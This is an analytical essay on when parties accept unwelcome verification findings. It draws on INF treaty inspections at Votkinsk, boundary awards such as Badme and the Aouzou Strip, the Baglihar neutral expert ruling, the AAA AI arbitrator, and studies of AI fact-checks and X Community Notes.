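American congressmen visited the disputed Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in September 1987 and reached conclusions that neither government could have liked. They found that the radar would violate the 1972 treaty if the Soviets switched it on, but that it was badly suited to the missile-defence role the Pentagon had claimed for it.

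### Inspectors at the factory gates

Under the missile treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and thirty Soviet inspectors lived near one at Magna, Utah. The Votkinsk factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The Americans had to make sure no SS-20 left by rail.

Each side owned its instruments and installed them on the other's territory, with help from the host's engineers. In Utah, the Soviets at first used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check whether cargo was large enough to be a banned missile stage. American escorts watched and confirmed the measurements, so neither side could later claim a different result. A joint commission in Geneva dealt with questions that the inspectors and escorts could not settle on site.

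The worst dispute concerned CargoScan, an American X-ray machine big enough to scan a railway carriage. *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, a Moscow Times article by one of the American inspectors, explains that the Soviets worried the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and reveal details of its design. When a missile left the factory on March 1, 1990, the Americans insisted on a scan and the Soviets said the machine was not ready. Both sides guarded the carriage in an inspection building while their governments argued.

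On March 9 the Soviets opened the canister at the Americans' request. It held a three-stage missile that appeared to be an SS-25, not the two-stage SS-20. The Soviets then sent off that missile and two more without scans. Washington protested but called the incident an "ambiguity" rather than a violation. Experts from both governments spent five days at the factory and changed the operating procedures to meet Soviet concerns. The scans began before the end of the month.

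Two features of the treaty helped. The inspectors had the right to ask for an open canister, which let them settle the immediate question without the disputed machine. Each country also had inspectors at the other's gate, so a side that became unreasonable could expect the same treatment in return. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised how the Americans were treating their colleagues in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 33 arms control treaties in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* and found that those between two parties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time.

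But Votkinsk is weaker evidence against the sceptics than its reputation suggests, because the Soviets were cleared when the canister was opened, and inspectors there never confronted them with a banned missile. When the United States later accused Russia of breaking the same treaty with the 9M729 missile, the two governments had no agreed way to measure its range.

The sceptics can also point to which countries accept such inspections. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the verification rules of 31 agreements from 0 to 100, and the 1987 treaty came third with 53.74. The paper attributes the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning that both sides were equally able and willing to demand strict checks. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, but the explanation fits Votkinsk. It is less encouraging for an army with no satellites or AI system of its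 own, because that army has little to offer in exchange for access to its enemy's.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, think nuclear inspections worked because they used physical measurements that trained experts could check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable method. Their explanation fits measurements made with a tape, but the seismologists of 1959 also had physical measurements and still split by nationality, because estimating a bomb's size from ground shaking required a chain of assumptions. An AI output about guns under trees is closer to the seismologists' problem than to a tape measurement, which is another reason to use the detector only to tell inspectors where to look.

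### Boundary awards and jointly appointed experts

Boundary disputes are a harder test because the loser may have to give up land. In 1965 India and Pakistan fought over the Rann of Kutch, a salt marsh on their border, and agreed to send the dispute to three arbitrators. Each government chose one, and the United Nations Secretary-General chose the third. The two countries fought a much larger war that September, but neither abandoned the arbitration. In 1968 the tribunal awarded Pakistan about a tenth of the disputed area. Indian opposition politicians protested and citizens went to court to stop the transfer, but India carried out the award.

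Libya gave up more when it withdrew from the Aouzou Strip, which it had occupied and fought Chad over. In 1989 the two governments agreed to go to the International Court of Justice if talks failed. In February 1994 the court awarded the whole strip to Chad on the basis of a 1955 treaty. Libyan troops had left by the end of May, and United Nations observers monitored the withdrawal.

These cases meet most of the conditions for a fair test of the sceptical view. The parties had recently been at war, the award hurt the loser, and the loser could have refused to withdraw. But other pressures also mattered. Libya, for example, was under United Nations sanctions over the Lockerbie bombing and probably had reasons to avoid another confrontation. Both awards were also based largely on old treaties, maps and official conduct, so the losers had to accept a legal ruling more than a disputed observation.

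A technical dispute over the Baglihar dam is closer to the armies' problem. India was building the dam on a river that flows into Pakistan, and Pakistan feared that India could use it to control the water. Their 1960 treaty on the Indus rivers allowed a neutral expert to decide engineering questions, and the World Bank appointed a Swiss engineer, Raymond Lafitte. In 2007 he approved the gates that Pakistan most objected to, but reduced the dam's height by 1.5 metres and its working storage from 37.5 to 32.56 million cubic metres. Both governments accepted his decision, helped by the fact that each could tell its public that Lafitte had agreed with it on something. That is harder when the only question is whether six howitzers are in a wood.

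The Indus arrangement did not hold up in every later dispute. India boycotted a court of arbitration that took up two other dams, arguing that the court had no authority to hear the case. In April 2025, India suspended its participation in the treaty after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir.

Ethiopia and Eritrea show how a government can promise to accept a finding and then resist it for years. They went to war in 1998 after a clash near the village of Badme, and tens of thousands of people died. Their peace agreement of December 2000 created a five-member boundary commission. Each government named two members, and those four chose a president. The commission had to apply three colonial treaties and international law, and could not divide the land as it thought fair. Both governments promised to treat its decision as final and binding.

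The commission announced the boundary in April 2002. Both governments welcomed it, and Ethiopia told its people that it had won the village of Badme. But the decision's maps did not show the village, and Ethiopia objected when it became clear that the line put Badme in Eritrea. In 2003 its prime minister called that part of the decision illegal and unjust. The next year Ethiopia accepted the decision "in principle" but asked for further talks, and its troops stayed in the village.

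Surveyors could not put up boundary pillars without Ethiopia's cooperation, so the commission used aerial photographs to work out the coordinates of each boundary point and gave the governments a year to mark the line themselves. When they had not done so by November 2007, it declared that the boundary stood at those coordinates. Eritrea accepted this, but Ethiopia rejected it. In 2018 a new Ethiopian prime minister promised to carry out the decision in full, and the two countries made peace, but they did not mark the border.

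Ethiopia had agreed to the method before it knew the result, and it was happy with the decision while it thought it had won. More accurate coordinates could not have helped, because Ethiopia objected to the line itself. The war had made Badme very hard to give up, and no outside power was prepared to penalize Ethiopia much for staying. In terms of the earlier arithmetic on denial, an agreement made in advance increases what a government loses by refusing a finding, since refusing also breaks its word. For Ethiopia, that loss was still too small to make it accept the line.

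### Consenting to an AI arbitrator

Companies can now agree on an AI system before it decides anything. In arbitration, the two sides of a dispute hire a private judge whose decision courts normally enforce. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced that an AI system could take on part of this job from November 3, 2025. The system handles only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without hearing witnesses. The lawyer Dominic Sinnott notes that both parties must opt in.

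*AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) describes a system that reads the submissions, identifies the issues and summarises the case. The parties can then comment on the summary, which is a useful safeguard because they can point out a misreading before it affects the result. The system drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and issues. A losing party can therefore accept or challenge a named person's judgment.

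The American Arbitration Association (2025) estimates that its AI arbitrator saves 20–25% of the time and at least 35% of the cost of an ordinary case of this type. It published those figures before the service opened, so they can't come from completed cases. By March 2026 the AI arbitrator had not produced any awards, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides have to agree to use it. No party had yet lost a case before it, so nobody could study how losing parties react.

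The association also offers a simulator, which predicts an outcome from one party's submission. It hopes the tool will make companies less sceptical, but the simulator could also discourage consent. Suppose the AI service would save a builder $10,500 of the $30,000 that ordinary arbitration would cost. If the builder knows nothing about how the system tends to decide, the saving is a good reason to agree. If the simulator predicts an award $20,000 lower than a human would give, the builder should refuse, because the loss would outweigh the saving. Companies that want the benefit of agreeing in advance should write the AI arbitrator into the contract, before either side knows what the dispute will be about.

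The parties may also need to consent to how much of the work the AI does. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. It asks how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious errors, such as invented cases. A service that discloses the AI's role from the start avoids this detection problem.

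### Fact-checks that go against one's own side

Experiments on the public can test reactions to unwelcome AI findings on a much larger scale. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand examined about 1.7 million fact-checking requests that users of the social network X made to two AI systems, Grok and Perplexity, in 2025. They also ran an experiment on 1,592 Americans, in which reading an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when participants knew that Grok had written the fact-check, their reactions divided along party lines. Perplexity's fact-checks did not have this effect.

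Grok belongs to Elon Musk, who has been prominent in American politics, so people may have been judging its owner. People could likewise judge a detector by the army that owns it. Neither system was clearly more accurate. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers about 55% of the time and Perplexity 58%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time.

People can also change their minds after a longer exchange. In a study of 2,190 Americans published in 2024, a conversation with an AI model reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In a 2025 follow-up with 955 participants, some were told they were talking to an AI system and others that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations worked about equally well either way, so the facts seem to have mattered more than who presented them.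 However, persuasiveness is a poor sign of accuracy. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, the methods that made AI models more persuasive on political issues also tended to make them less accurate.

X's Community Notes take a different approach, by selecting corrections that people who usually disagree both find helpful. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. The program that chooses which notes to display models each rating as

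rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the average rating, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater is, and *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ is how well the note fits the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's appeal across viewpoints. In the published version of the program, a note normally needs an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 to appear. A note that one camp loves and the other hates gets a large *f*ₙ and a small *i*ₙ, so it stays hidden however many people support it.

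The best evidence that these notes influence the people they criticise comes from a 2025 study of 264,600 posts. Researchers compared posts whose notes had just passed the threshold with posts whose notes had just missed it. People were 32% more likely to delete their post if the note was shown publicly. Some may have been embarrassed without being convinced, but deleting the post still counts as acceptance.

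AI can help write such notes. In an experiment published in 2025, a language model combined several proposed notes on the same post into new ones, and a second program picked the version most likely to appeal to people in different camps. For 100 posts, participants preferred the chosen version to the best existing note 75% of the time, but the study did not measure whether a post's author would accept such a note.

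No experiment has given the same losing side both an ordinary AI finding and one selected because opposing camps approved of it, with something serious at stake. Survey participants lose nothing by admitting a mistake, and people who delete a post lose very little, but a government that accepts a finding against it may lose land, and a litigant may lose money. Superiors can also punish officials for conceding, whereas citizens can change their minds in private. The experiments are a better guide to how an accusing army might convince publics and distant allies, since they too lose little by believing a finding.

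The selection rule also has a drawback. About nine in ten proposed notes never appear, often because too few people from different camps rate them helpful. Two armies could adopt a similar rule and publish a finding only if members from both sides of a joint panel endorsed it. A finding that passed would be very hard for either army to dismiss. But an army that had left its howitzers in the wood could order its panel members to vote against every report of them, so the panel would need a way to send inspectors when it could not agree.
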